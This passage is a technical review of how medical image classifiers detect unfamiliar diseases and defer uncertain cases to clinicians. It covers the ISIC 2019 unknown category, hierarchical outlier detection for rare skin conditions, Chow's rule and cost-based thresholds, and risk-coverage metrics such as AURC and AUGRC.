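In medical tests, accuracy on known classes doesn't closely track AUROC, which measures how well a model separates known classes from unknown ones. On TissueMNIST, the method of Aditya and colleagues had a higher AUROC than the older simplex classifier (74.3% against 70.5%) but lower accuracy on known cell types (67.3% against 77.4%). Its OSCR, which counts both, was also lower (53.0% against 57.1%), so a hospital that looked only at AUROC would have chosen the worse system. In Vishal and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, the version with the highest accuracy, 87.3%, had the lowest AUROC, 70.8%. Adding a term that pushes the classes apart lowered accuracy by half a point and raised AUROC to 81.4%. In the blood cell experiment of Liu and colleagues, accuracy stayed at 98.3% while AUROC rose by four points.

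These comparisons change what the network is trained to do, so they don't rule out the pattern that Vaze and colleagues saw most clearly, in which a more accurate version of the same network also rejects better. They do show that known-class accuracy can't replace a test of rejection. Two skin classifiers with the same accuracy may differ by ten points in how well they spot an unseen lesion. Finding out whether the pattern holds in medicine would require training one kind of classifier to several levels of accuracy and measuring rejection at each.

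### Common classes as stand-ins for rare diseases

These benchmarks contain almost no rare diseases, which is the main objection to them. Researchers take a dataset of common classes, hide some of them at random and treat those as the unknowns. In BloodMNIST, the hidden classes are types of blood cell rather than diseases, and the cells come from people with no infection or blood disorder. TissueMNIST contains types of kidney cell. The MedMNIST images are also only 28 by 28 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail that a pathologist or dermatologist would use to recognise something unusual.

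The benchmarks also hide too few classes. Scheirer and colleagues measure this with "openness", which is 0% when a system has trained on every class it will meet and approaches 100% as the unseen ones multiply:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are the ones the system has to name. Openness is 18% with four known cell types and four hidden ones, and 54% with Roy and Ren's 26 common and 199 rarer skin conditions. More hidden classes seem to lower performance. When Ge and Wang increased the number of hidden skin conditions from one to three, the AUROC of OpenMax fell from 84.8% to 71.2%, although the classifier also had fewer known conditions to learn from.

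There are two good reasons to test with a hidden common disease. First, hiding a common class gives researchers hundreds or thousands of test cases, while nobody can measure a rejection rate for a rare condition that has only one image. Second, hidden classes from the same dataset usually share the cameras, hospitals and image processing of the known ones, so a score can't succeed just by picking up a different scanner. In that respect, a hidden common disease is a fairer test than a rare disease from another hospital's collection.

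Neither reply addresses the random choice of which classes to hide. Vaze and colleagues found that performance depends much more on which categories are unseen than on how many, but openness measures only the number. They therefore built separate "easy" and "hard" tests based on how closely the unseen categories resemble the known ones. A medical test could similarly hide the diseases that clinicians most often mistake for a known one and report that result separately, since an average over random choices mixes these diseases with others that look nothing like the known classes.

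It is unclear whether the stand-ins make rare diseases seem easier or harder to reject than they are. Some rare diseases look bizarre and would be easier to reject than a common one that researchers hold out, while others can pass for a common disease. The benchmarks may be too optimistic for networks that have already trained on a large general collection of images. Vaze and colleagues traced one network's unusually good rejection of unseen categories to its earlier training, which had included those categories. A network trained on millions of medical images could have the same hidden advantage with a held-out common disease, but not with a disease too rare to appear in the collection.

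## Giving the classifier an "unknown" answer

A novelty score is of little use to a hospital until the system turns it into an answer such as "unknown". In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a competition that tested how well developers could do this. ISIC keeps the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, which are close-ups of the skin taken through a magnifying lens that removes surface glare.

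### The ninth category in the ISIC 2019 challenge

ISIC (2019) gave entrants 25,331 training images in eight categories, including moles, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and asked them to sort the test images into nine. Entrants knew in advance about the ninth category, "none of the others", but the training data contained no examples of it. It made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to Ma, Han and Liu (2026) in *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

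The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each category, averaged over all nine. The unknown images made up a quarter of the test but counted for only a ninth of the score. An entrant who never answered "unknown" could still reach 88.9%, while every familiar lesion wrongly labelled "unknown" lowered the accuracy for its true category.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed the entries from 64 teams. The winning team collected its own pictures of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, and trained a model on them. Other teams used eight-class models that could reject an image from every class, or measured how evenly the classifier spread its probabilities.

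*Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy* (Pacheco, Ali and Trappenberg, 2019) describes an entry that came third in the image-only contest. The team tried two methods. For one, they cut 1,239 patches of bare skin out of the training images and trained a network to tell them from lesions, because the organisers had indicated that the ninth category contained only images of skin. The network was 99% accurate on the team's own test patches but flagged only 45 of the competition images.

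Their second method used entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

$$h = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, 1 when two classes share it equally, and 3 when all eight do. Pacheco and colleagues used validation images to set an entropy cut-off for each class, and treated any image above it as unknown. This flagged many ordinary lesions that were ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, because the classifier often splits its probability between lookalikes such as moles and melanomas. They therefore added a second check, which kept a flagged image as "unknown" only if its probabilities looked more like the classifier's typical wrong prediction than its typical right one. But the only wrong predictions they could learn from were mistakes about familiar diseases, so the check was not based on any examples of unseen ones.

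The entropy rule flagged 944 test images when applied to the average of 13 networks, and 579 when applied to the average of the best three. Even if every flagged image was unknown, the rule found at most 46% of the unknown images with 13 networks and at most 28% with three. The bare-skin network found at most 2%.

The 25 best algorithms did no better on the full test set. They recognised 11% of the unknown images on average, which is what random guessing among nine answers would give. The winning algorithm recognised 1.6%. Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to classify 1,269 of the test images, in batches of 30. The dermatologists recognised 26% of the unknown images, compared with an average of 6% for all the algorithms and 1% for the top three. The top three algorithms beat the dermatologists on most of the familiar categories.

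The scoring may be part of the reason. The winner's balanced accuracy was 63.6%, which implies an average of about 71% on the eight familiar categories. Matching the dermatologists on unknown images would have added only 2.7 points to that score, so teams had more to gain from improving on the familiar categories. The dermatologists would probably do better than 26% in a clinic, where they could examine the patient and ask whether a pink mark is an old scar.

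Most of the unknown images showed harmless conditions, mainly scars and inflammation such as eczema and psoriasis. The top 25 algorithms gave 47.1% of them a malignant diagnosis: basal cell carcinoma for 32.4%, melanoma for 7.8% and squamous cell carcinoma for 6.9%. They labelled another 15% as actinic keratosis, which the benchmark of Bungert and colleagues counts as malignant. Including those would raise the share to about 62%. Colour seems to explain much of the error. Basal cell carcinomas are often pink, and the algorithms gave that label to 44% of scars and 36% of inflammatory lesions. They labelled 31% of normal variants, such as patches of darker skin, as melanoma. If doctors had acted on these answers, the main harm would have been unnecessary biopsies and worry rather than missed cancers.

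It is unclear whether the ninth answer has improved since. Ma and colleagues tested a newer network that combines the photograph with the patient's age, sex and lesion site, and answers "unknown" whenever its top probability is below 60%. They report that it classified 70.2% of the test images correctly, against 56.0% for a similar network without the patient data. The 70.2% covers both familiar and unknown images, and it is hard to reconcile with their other results. Even if the network recognized every unknown image, it would need to label at least 60% of the familiar ones correctly to reach that figure. What appears to be the same network labeled only 48.5% of familiar validation images correctly.

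Their balanced accuracy of 75.4% can't be compared with the 2019 winner's 63.6% either, because they average sensitivity and specificity within each category. A system that never answers "unknown" has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity for that category, so it would score 50% on it under their definition and 0% under ISIC's.

Other researchers avoid the problem by excluding unknown images, which a hospital could not do. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports results on the official test set after removing all such images, on the grounds that the system had only eight categories.

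### Training with examples of rare diseases

The ISIC entrants had no labelled examples of the ninth category, but hospital archives often hold a few cases each of many rare diseases. These are too few to teach the classifier to recognise each disease reliably, but together they might teach it what "something else" looks like. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways to use such cases. The paper is the full account of the Google skin study that Roy and Ren summarise.

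**Outlier exposure** keeps the original list of classes and trains the network to be unsure about rare cases. For a common condition, the training penalty is the usual $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For a rare one, the network instead gets a penalty that is smallest when it spreads its probability evenly over all $K$ common classes:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

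For a rare case, a classifier with 26 common conditions should ideally assign each condition a probability of 3.8%. The system then defers any patient whose highest probability is low to a clinician.

A **single reject class** is more direct. Developers add one more output to the network, label every rare training case "other", and use the probability of "other" as the novelty score. This lets softmax move probability away from the known diseases. But the "other" class is hard to learn because its cases don't look alike. In the Google study, it covered 68 conditions, including tattoos, hairy tongue, yellow nail syndrome and angiosarcoma (a rare cancer of the blood vessels).

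**Hierarchical outlier detection**, which Guha Roy and colleagues propose, gives each rare training condition its own output, even if it has only one or two cases. The novelty score is the sum of these outputs:

$$p(\text{out}) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{rare}} p_c$$

Suppose a patient has a rare disease that was absent from the training data. The network might give melanoma 25%, a mole 15%, and spread the other 60% over dozens of rare conditions it was trained on, none of them above 10%. Melanoma is the top output, but a system that defers patients when the rare conditions total more than 50% would defer this one. It doesn't matter which rare conditions received the probability, since the patient has none of them.

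The training penalty, or loss, has two terms:

$$L = -\log p_y - \lambda \log p_{\text{group}}$$

The first term rewards the network for naming the exact condition. In the second, $p_{\text{group}}$ is the total probability of the group, common or rare, that contains the correct condition. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the network gives the correct condition a probability of 20% for a training photograph of angiosarcoma. If another 40% lies on other rare conditions, the group total is 60% and the penalty is 1.61 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 1.66. If that 40% lies on common conditions, the group total is 20% and the penalty is 1.77. The penalty is therefore smaller for confusing two rare diseases than for mistaking a rare disease for a common one. This is meant to teach the network what rare conditions have in common, as well as what each looks like, so that an unseen rare condition also raises the rare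 group's total.

### A test on 65 unseen skin conditions

The study used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras, and several dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The researchers assigned 68 of the 199 rare conditions to training, 66 to tuning and 65 to the final test. The sets did not overlap, so the classifier had to label diseases absent from its training data as "other". This makes the test harder than real use, where some patients would have one of the 68 training conditions.

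"Rare" here means rare in this collection. The 65 test conditions include Kaposi's sarcoma, but also chickenpox, shingles, rosacea and ingrown hairs, which dermatologists see regularly. Some of the rare conditions are closely related to common ones. For example, infected eczema and irritant contact dermatitis are on the rare list, while eczema and allergic contact dermatitis are on the common one. No method is likely to distinguish all such related conditions in photographs.

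The first five rows below are averages over five training runs of a single model. The third column shows the share of common cases the system would also defer if its cut-off were low enough to catch 95% of rare cases.

| Method | AUROC | Common cases also deferred | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, no rare cases in training | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
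| Single reject class | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| One output per rare condition, no group term | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical outlier detection ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five hierarchical models | 83.0% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Outlier exposure hardly improved on plain softmax. Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax, at 68.1%, perhaps because some of the common conditions had too few cases to estimate reliably how their features vary. The largest gains in rejection for a single model came from giving the rare cases their own output and then splitting that output by condition. The splitting also raised accuracy on the common conditions by almost three points over a single reject class.

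The group term matters less for AUROC, adding 1.1 points, which is about as large as the variation between training runs. It did cut the share of common cases that were deferred by seven points, well beyond that variation, but only at a low weight. When the researchers raised the weight $\lambda$ to 1, AUROC fell to 71.3%, below plain softmax, and accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%. They seem to have chosen 0.1 after comparing the settings on the test set, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new patients.

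All of these single models started from a network pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs. With three other starting networks, the hierarchical method again had a higher AUROC than the single reject class, by about two points each time, but accuracy on the common conditions dropped by 2.3 to 5.3 points. A hospital would have to check both AUROC and accuracy on its own classifier.

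Training on more rare conditions improved rejection. AUROC was 73.1% with 17 of them (230 cases), 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68 (1,111 cases). Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and suggest that still more conditions might help. The evidence for this is weak, since the last two steps added only 1.3 and 0.7 points and results varied by about a point between runs. These counts also leave out another 1,082 rare cases, from the 66 tuning conditions, that the researchers used to choose the best version of each model.

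The final system averages five models, which a search procedure picked from 40 because they worked best together on the tuning cases. Three were pretrained only on everyday photographs, and two were also pretrained on unlabelled skin photographs. Averaging five models of the first kind gave an AUROC of 81.6%, so most of the improvement over a single model came from averaging and the rest from mixing the two kinds.

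Dermatologists graded each test condition by the worst outcome it could cause if untreated. The ensemble's AUROC was 89.2% for high-risk conditions, 81.4% for medium-risk ones and 83.3% for low-risk ones. The most dangerous conditions were the easiest to flag, which is encouraging, although that group had only 64 cases. By skin type, AUROC was 82.9% for pale and white skin, 84.3% for beige, 84.8% for brown, and 94.3% for dark brown and black skin. The last figure comes from 28 common and 18 rare cases, which is far too few to conclude that the system works better on dark skin.

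### What 95% detection means for workload

An AUROC of 83% sounds respectable, but the workload behind it is heavy. Suppose 1,000 patients use the ensemble, 20% of them have a rare condition (as in the collection from which the study drew its data), and the hospital sets the cut-off to catch 95% of the rare cases:

| | Deferred to a clinician | Answered by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 200 patients with a rare condition | 190 | 10 |
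| 800 patients with a common condition | 491 | 309 |
| Total | 681 | 319 |

The system diagnoses fewer than a third of the patients itself, and 72% of those it defers have a condition it was trained to diagnose. The alternatives would defer even more patients at the same detection rate, with 578 of the 800 deferred by the single reject class and 650 by plain softmax.

This calculation treats the rare conditions as the positive group in the study's "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Guha Roy and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but their score is the probability that a case is an outlier, and they separately label the one measure that treats common cases as positive. Some papers use the opposite convention, under which the same 61.4% would describe a system that defers only 40 of the 800 common patients but misses 123 of the 200 rare ones.

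Whether 491 extra referrals are worth it depends on what they cost compared with a wrong diagnosis. Guha Roy and colleagues put rough numbers on this in a cost matrix, which a dermatologist checked:

| | System gives a diagnosis | System defers |
|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare condition | 1 | 0 |

For the 1,000 patients above, answering everyone would give a total penalty of about 390, from roughly 190 wrong diagnoses among the common conditions (at 76.3% accuracy) and all 200 rare cases. Deferring everyone would give a penalty of 400. With selective deferral at 95% detection, the missed rare cases add 10 and the extra referrals add 246. The 309 common patients who get an answer add at most 73, provided the system is at least as accurate on them as on common patients in general. The total is then at most 329, so by this measure selective deferral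 is better than answering or deferring everyone.

The researchers acknowledge that the matrix leaves out a lot. It gives the same penalty for mistaking one harmless rash for another as for mistaking angiosarcoma for a bruise-like stain. It gives no penalty for referring a patient with a rare condition, although a clinician still has to see that patient. The ensemble's penalty was lowest when it caught 92% of the rare cases, but 44% of the test cases were rare. In a clinic where 20% of cases are rare, catching more of them would prevent fewer errors for each unnecessary referral, so the cut-off with the lowest penalty would probably catch a smaller share.

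### What can accompany "unknown"

A clinician learns very little from the label "unknown", since the case could be a scar, an infection or a rare cancer. Two lines of recent work could add information, one by describing what the image shows and the other by sorting unknown cases into groups.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*, take the first approach with CT scans of the liver. They train their model to output findings instead of disease names. It learns to locate 40 findings, such as "low density", "well-defined margin" or "rim arterial enhancement" (a bright edge soon after contrast dye is injected), and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 at every point of the scan. For each diagnosis, a fixed rule based on clinical guidelines then combines two to five findings. A cyst, for example, requires water density, no arterial enhancement, a well-defined margin, homogeneous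 density and a round or oval shape.

The rule works like a strict "and". It takes a weighted average of the scores $a_m$ of the required findings, in which the lowest score counts most:

$$S = \frac{\sum_m a_m e^{-10 a_m}}{\sum_m e^{-10 a_m}}$$

If three required findings score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the disease scores 0.74. If the third finding scores 0.1 instead, the disease scores 0.10, although the ordinary average would be 0.6.

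Adding a disease requires a new rule but no new training. Hou and colleagues did this for two rare conditions, liver abscess and hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer), and report that their model found and located unseen diseases better than competing methods. When no rule fits, a model of this kind could also defer the patient to a radiologist and pass on the findings it detected. It might also defer an atypical case of a known disease, because one missing finding is enough to keep that disease's score low.

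Such descriptions may include findings that the lesion lacks. Radiologists' reports mentioned only 1.2 findings per lesion on average, so Hou and colleagues also labelled every training lesion with all the findings that its disease requires, whether or not the report recorded them. The model may therefore have learned to report all the textbook features of a disease it only partly recognises. That would be most misleading in an unfamiliar patient. The rules can also be loose. The rule for abscess requires only two findings, cystic composition and rim arterial enhancement, which another kind of lesion could also have.

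The second approach is category discovery. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Biomedicine Discovery*, object that open-set recognition puts every new disease into one "unknown" class, however different the diseases are. In category discovery, the system receives labelled images from known categories and unlabelled images from both known and new ones. It must assign each unlabelled image to a known category or to a new group that it forms itself.

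Tang and colleagues built three versions of this task. In one, the common diseases have labels and the rare ones don't. In another, only normal tissue has labels, and the system must find and group the abnormalities. The last hides some subtypes within each family of diseases. They argue that the same problem affects all three, which is that familiar content, such as normal tissue, dominates an image's features and drowns out a small lesion. Their remedy is to estimate the dominant direction $u$ in feature space, a vector of length 1, and subtract it from the features $x$ of each patch of the image:

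$$r = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

If a patch has features (5, 1) and the dominant direction is (1, 0), removing that direction leaves only the weak second feature, (0, 1), which might come from a lesion. The system adds this remainder back to its description of the image before grouping. Tang and colleagues report that this generally improved existing discovery methods, though some got worse on some groups of images.

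*MedXplore* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy gain of 8.5% over the strongest competing methods on several medical datasets. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, the method cut the rate at which new categories were mistaken for old ones from 14.5% to 0.8%. An "unknown" answer is meant to prevent this error, so the drop is important if it holds up elsewhere.

Neither method could replace that answer for an individual patient, because both learn from a whole pool of unlabelled images. They would be better suited to a periodic review, in which a hospital groups the cases its system has deferred and asks a specialist to identify each group. If a group were a real disease with enough cases, developers could add it to the classifier's list. But a group might instead reflect a new camera or a change in how staff take the pictures. He and colleagues also assume that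 the total number of categories is known in advance, but a hospital can't know how many diseases it hasn't yet identified. Neither method could find the rarest diseases, since a condition with a single case, like some of the 199 in the Google study, can't form a group.

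## Setting confidence thresholds between missed diagnoses and workload

The Google skin study assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to referring a patient with a common condition. Every confidence threshold implies relative penalties like these, even if nobody writes them down. Chi-Keung Chow worked out how the penalties determine the threshold in 1970, and researchers still start from his rule when they choose one.

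### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct diagnosis costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and deferring the patient costs $c$. If the top diagnosis has probability $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1 - p_{\max}$ on average. The system should therefore defer whenever

$$1 - p_{\max} > c \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p_{\max} < 1 - c$$

A deferral cost of 0.5 gives a confidence threshold of 50%, and a cost of 0.2 gives 80%. When the only answers are "ill" and "healthy", a cost of 0.2 means clearing patients whose probability of disease is below 20%, diagnosing those above 80%, and deferring everyone else. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this does not require exact probabilities. The system diagnoses a patient above 80% whether the figure is 88% or 96%. If the deferral cost is 0.5 or more, a two-answer system never needs to defer, because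 one of the answers is always at least 50% likely.

This version treats all errors alike. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version. The system calculates the expected loss of its best answer by weighting the loss from each possible error by its probability, and defers if the total exceeds the loss from deferring.

### Two thresholds when a miss costs more than a false alarm

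In medicine, missing a disease usually costs much more than a false alarm. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient has the disease, $M$ the cost of a miss, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $R$ the cost of a clinician's review. For now, assume that the clinician always gets the diagnosis right. The expected costs are then:

- $pM$ for clearing the patient;
- $(1-p)F$ for diagnosing the disease;
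- $R$ for deferring.

Deferring is cheaper than clearing when $pM > R$, and cheaper than diagnosing when $(1-p)F > R$. The system should therefore defer when

$$\frac{R}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{F}$$

If a missed diagnosis counts as much as 200 clinician reviews and a false alarm as much as 20, the lower threshold is 0.5% and the upper one is 95%. For a patient with a 3% chance of disease, the expected loss is equivalent to 6 reviews for clearing, 19.4 for diagnosing and 1 for deferring.

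The deferral zone vanishes when the lower threshold reaches the upper one, which happens when $R/M + R/F \geq 1$. If a miss is very costly, this requires a false alarm to cost about as little as a review. That could be true if a "diagnosis" only led to a cheap blood test, since the hospital could then order the test without asking a clinician first. The system then needs a single threshold, at the point where clearing and diagnosing cost the same:

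$$p = \frac{F}{M+F} = \frac{1}{1 + M/F}$$

Doctors have used the same reasoning without AI. *The threshold model revisited* describes the single threshold as the point where a doctor is indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third option, a further test, and derived two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the first threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the second. For a diagnostic AI, the further test is the clinician's review.

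The formulas need accurate probabilities, which classifiers often don't provide. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an alternative that uses the ROC curve, a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. Developers find the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost and use the scores at those points as the two thresholds. In theory this is equivalent to Chow's rule with unequal costs, and it still requires someone to specify the costs.

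### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The classifier either clears a patient or refers them to a clinician. The figures are invented but consistent with well-calibrated probabilities.

| | Clear below 0.1% | Clear below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients cleared | 3,960 | 6,930 |
| Ill patients cleared | 1 | 5 |
| Patients left for review | 6,039 | 3,065 |
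| Total misses if clinicians find every ill patient they see | 1 | 5 |
| Total misses if clinicians find 85% of them | about 16 | about 19 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1% to 0.5% saves 2,974 reviews and misses four more patients, an average of about 743 reviews per extra miss. The patients behind this average have quite different risks. Among those just above the 0.1% threshold, the hospital does 1,000 reviews for every ill patient it finds, so choosing that threshold implies that a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews. Choosing the 0.5% threshold implies that a miss is as bad as 200 reviews. The average is closer to 1,000 than to 200 because most of the patients between the two thresholds have risks near 0.1%.

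A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 500 reviews would do better with a threshold of 0.5% than 0.1%. The combined total would be equivalent to 5,565 reviews (3,065 actual reviews plus five misses at 500 each) instead of 6,539. The best threshold for this hospital would be 0.2%.

Clinical researchers often express this trade-off as net benefit. *Preparing for the bedside*, which describes a model that predicts postpartum depression, defines it for a threshold probability $P$ and $n$ patients as

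$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

At a threshold of 0.5%, the last factor is 1/199, so one detected case is worth 199 false alarms. This agrees with the figure of 200 reviews above, which also includes the review of the ill patient.

### When the clinician also makes mistakes

The last row of the table drops the assumption that clinicians are always right. At the lower threshold, clinicians see 99 ill patients and miss about 15, and the system misses one, for a total of about 16. At the higher threshold, clinicians see 95 and miss about 14, and the system misses five, for a total of about 19. Raising the threshold now adds 3.4 misses instead of 4. The relative increase shrinks far more, from fivefold to about a fifth, mostly because the totals now include clinicians' misses, which occur at both thresholds. The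 higher threshold saves about 875 reviews per extra miss, up from 743.

Fewer reviews might also make clinicians more accurate. In this example, they would have to find 88.6% of the ill patients they see, up from 85%, for the higher threshold to cause no extra misses. But they could also become less accurate. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI withheld some of its predictions than when they worked without AI, possibly because they took a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

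An imperfect reviewer also moves both thresholds. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for a diagnostic test with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$, and they apply to a clinician's review as well. In the notation used here, they are

$$p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{R + (1-Sp)F}{Se \cdot M + (1-Sp)F} \qquad p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{Sp \cdot F - R}{Sp \cdot F + (1-Se)M}$$

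As before, a miss counts as much as 200 reviews and a false alarm as much as 20. If the clinician finds 85% of ill patients instead of all of them, and still raises no false alarms, the lower threshold rises only from 0.5% to 0.6%, while the upper threshold falls from 95% to 38%. If the clinician also wrongly diagnoses 5% of healthy patients, the lower threshold rises to 1.2%.

For example, a patient with a 50% chance of disease still has a 13% chance if the clinician finds nothing. With these penalties for errors, diagnosing is better than clearing whenever the chance is above 9.1%, so the patient should be diagnosed as ill whatever the clinician concludes, and the review is wasted. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes the same argument about a tuberculosis test in Uganda. A negative result should stop treatment if the patient's prior risk is moderate, but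 it shouldn't change the decision if that risk is high enough, so there is no need to test.

The 38% figure is probably too low for most diseases. The formula assumes that the clinician is equally likely to miss every ill patient, but patients given a high probability by the model are often obviously ill. A hospital could instead measure how well its clinicians do on each kind of case and train the deferral rule on the results, which is called learning to defer.

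### Coverage and selective risk

Many hospitals can't say how many reviews a missed cancer is worth. Franc, Prusa and Voracek note that the two costs may not even have the same units. They describe two other ways to set the threshold, based on quantities that a hospital can measure:

- **coverage**, the share of cases the system answers itself;
- **selective risk**, the error rate among those answers (or their average cost, if errors differ in seriousness).

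A hospital can set the highest selective risk it will accept and answer as many patients as possible within that limit, or it can fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that Chow's solution applies to both problems. The system ranks patients by the expected loss from answering and defers those above a cut-off. It may have to choose at random among patients tied at the cut-off. A hospital that fixes its coverage therefore also implicitly sets how serious it considers an error relative to a deferral.

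A **risk-coverage curve** plots selective risk at every possible coverage. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, reports the figures for one on hospital records, where a model sorted 10,000 admissions into 12 care pathways:

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

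The confidence score works well here, since accuracy rises at every step. But the system could take over very little of the work at an accuracy a hospital might accept.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always improve accuracy. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, the patients in every band just below a cut-off are labelled no more accurately than those above it. In a test on film ratings, where people's tastes changed over time, discarding the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the average error, but discarding 25% made it larger than discarding none. The confidence score was based on the number of past ratings, which gave no information about changes in taste. A diagnostic model could have a similar problem after a hospital changes its scanners.

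Even a perfect confidence score can only pick out correct answers that the model has already given. If a model is right for 46 of 1,000 patients and answers 100 of them, at most 46 of those answers can be right. Accuracy among the answers can't exceed overall accuracy divided by coverage, the share of patients for whom the model gives an answer. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) use this limit to rule out models before tuning a threshold. They gave patients' findings to eight small language models of the kind a hospital could run itself. On diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, the best of them ranked the right disease first in 4.6% of cases, so at 10% coverage at most 46% of its answers could be right. The strongest model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached 22.4%, which is high enough that the limit no longer restricts accuracy at 10% coverage,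 but doesn't guarantee that its confidence picks out the right cases.

### Summarising the curve

Researchers usually summarize a risk-coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. A lower AURC is better. As Franc and colleagues explain, this is the error rate to expect if someone picks the coverage at random, whereas a hospital would choose it deliberately.

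*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. Suppose two systems each diagnose ten patients and get two wrong. System A's errors are its most and least confident answers, while system B's are its fifth and sixth most confident. Both are 80% accurate and have an AUROC of 50% for separating correct from wrong answers, but A's AURC is 30% and B's is 15%. A's is higher because its selective risk is 100% when it answers for only one patient, and that single error continues to raise the curve as coverage grows.

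They propose dividing the number of errors among the answers by all patients instead of by those the system answered. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is the share of all patients who get a wrong answer without being deferred, averaged over coverages. With accuracy $a$ and the same kind of AUROC, it equals

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

This gives 10% for both systems. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of them. On one set of everyday photographs, the method that was worse in both accuracy and ranking scored better on AURC because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Medical datasets contain many such images.

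However, a hospital that lets a system answer only its most confident 10% of cases has good reason to care about confident errors. Systems A and B have the same AUGRC, but at that setting A would be dangerous and B would make no errors. Traub and colleagues accept that some uses call for measuring only part of the curve. A hospital that knows roughly what coverage it wants should compare systems at that coverage.

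Neither number shows how serious the errors are if it counts every error as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves but cause different total harm. For example, one might confidently mistake eczema for psoriasis where the other mistakes a melanoma for a mole. Published AURCs can also be hard to compare. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained and tested its model five times on different splits of the data. It warns that pooling the predictions can give an appreciably different AURC from averaging the five separate AURCs, because each version of the model scales its confidence differently.

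### How many patients it takes to trust a threshold

A threshold may have worked on past patients by luck. If a test clears $m$ patients and none of them is ill, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true share of ill patients among those it clears is below about $3/m$. Showing that this share is under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cleared patients with no misses. In the worked example, the lower threshold cleared 3,961 patients and missed one, so the hospital could be 95% confident only that the share is below 0.12%.

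*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied a stricter version of this calculation to everyday photographs, accounting for the many thresholds and scores compared. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the best score let the model answer 84.8% of the test images with an error rate guaranteed, at 95% confidence, to be under 5%. The observed error rate was 2.05%. With 250 images, two of the five scores couldn't meet the guarantee at any threshold.

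Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 patients with very rare diseases, but the public collection they used has only 4,780.

### Fixed review capacity

The number of available clinicians often determines the threshold. In the worked example, a hospital with time for 3,065 reviews has to clear everyone with a risk below 0.5% without review, so it in effect treats one missed diagnosis as equivalent to 200 reviews. With twice the staff, it could treat a miss as equivalent to 1,000 reviews. The literature review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends considering beds and staff, as well as the model's sensitivity and specificity, when choosing alert thresholds.

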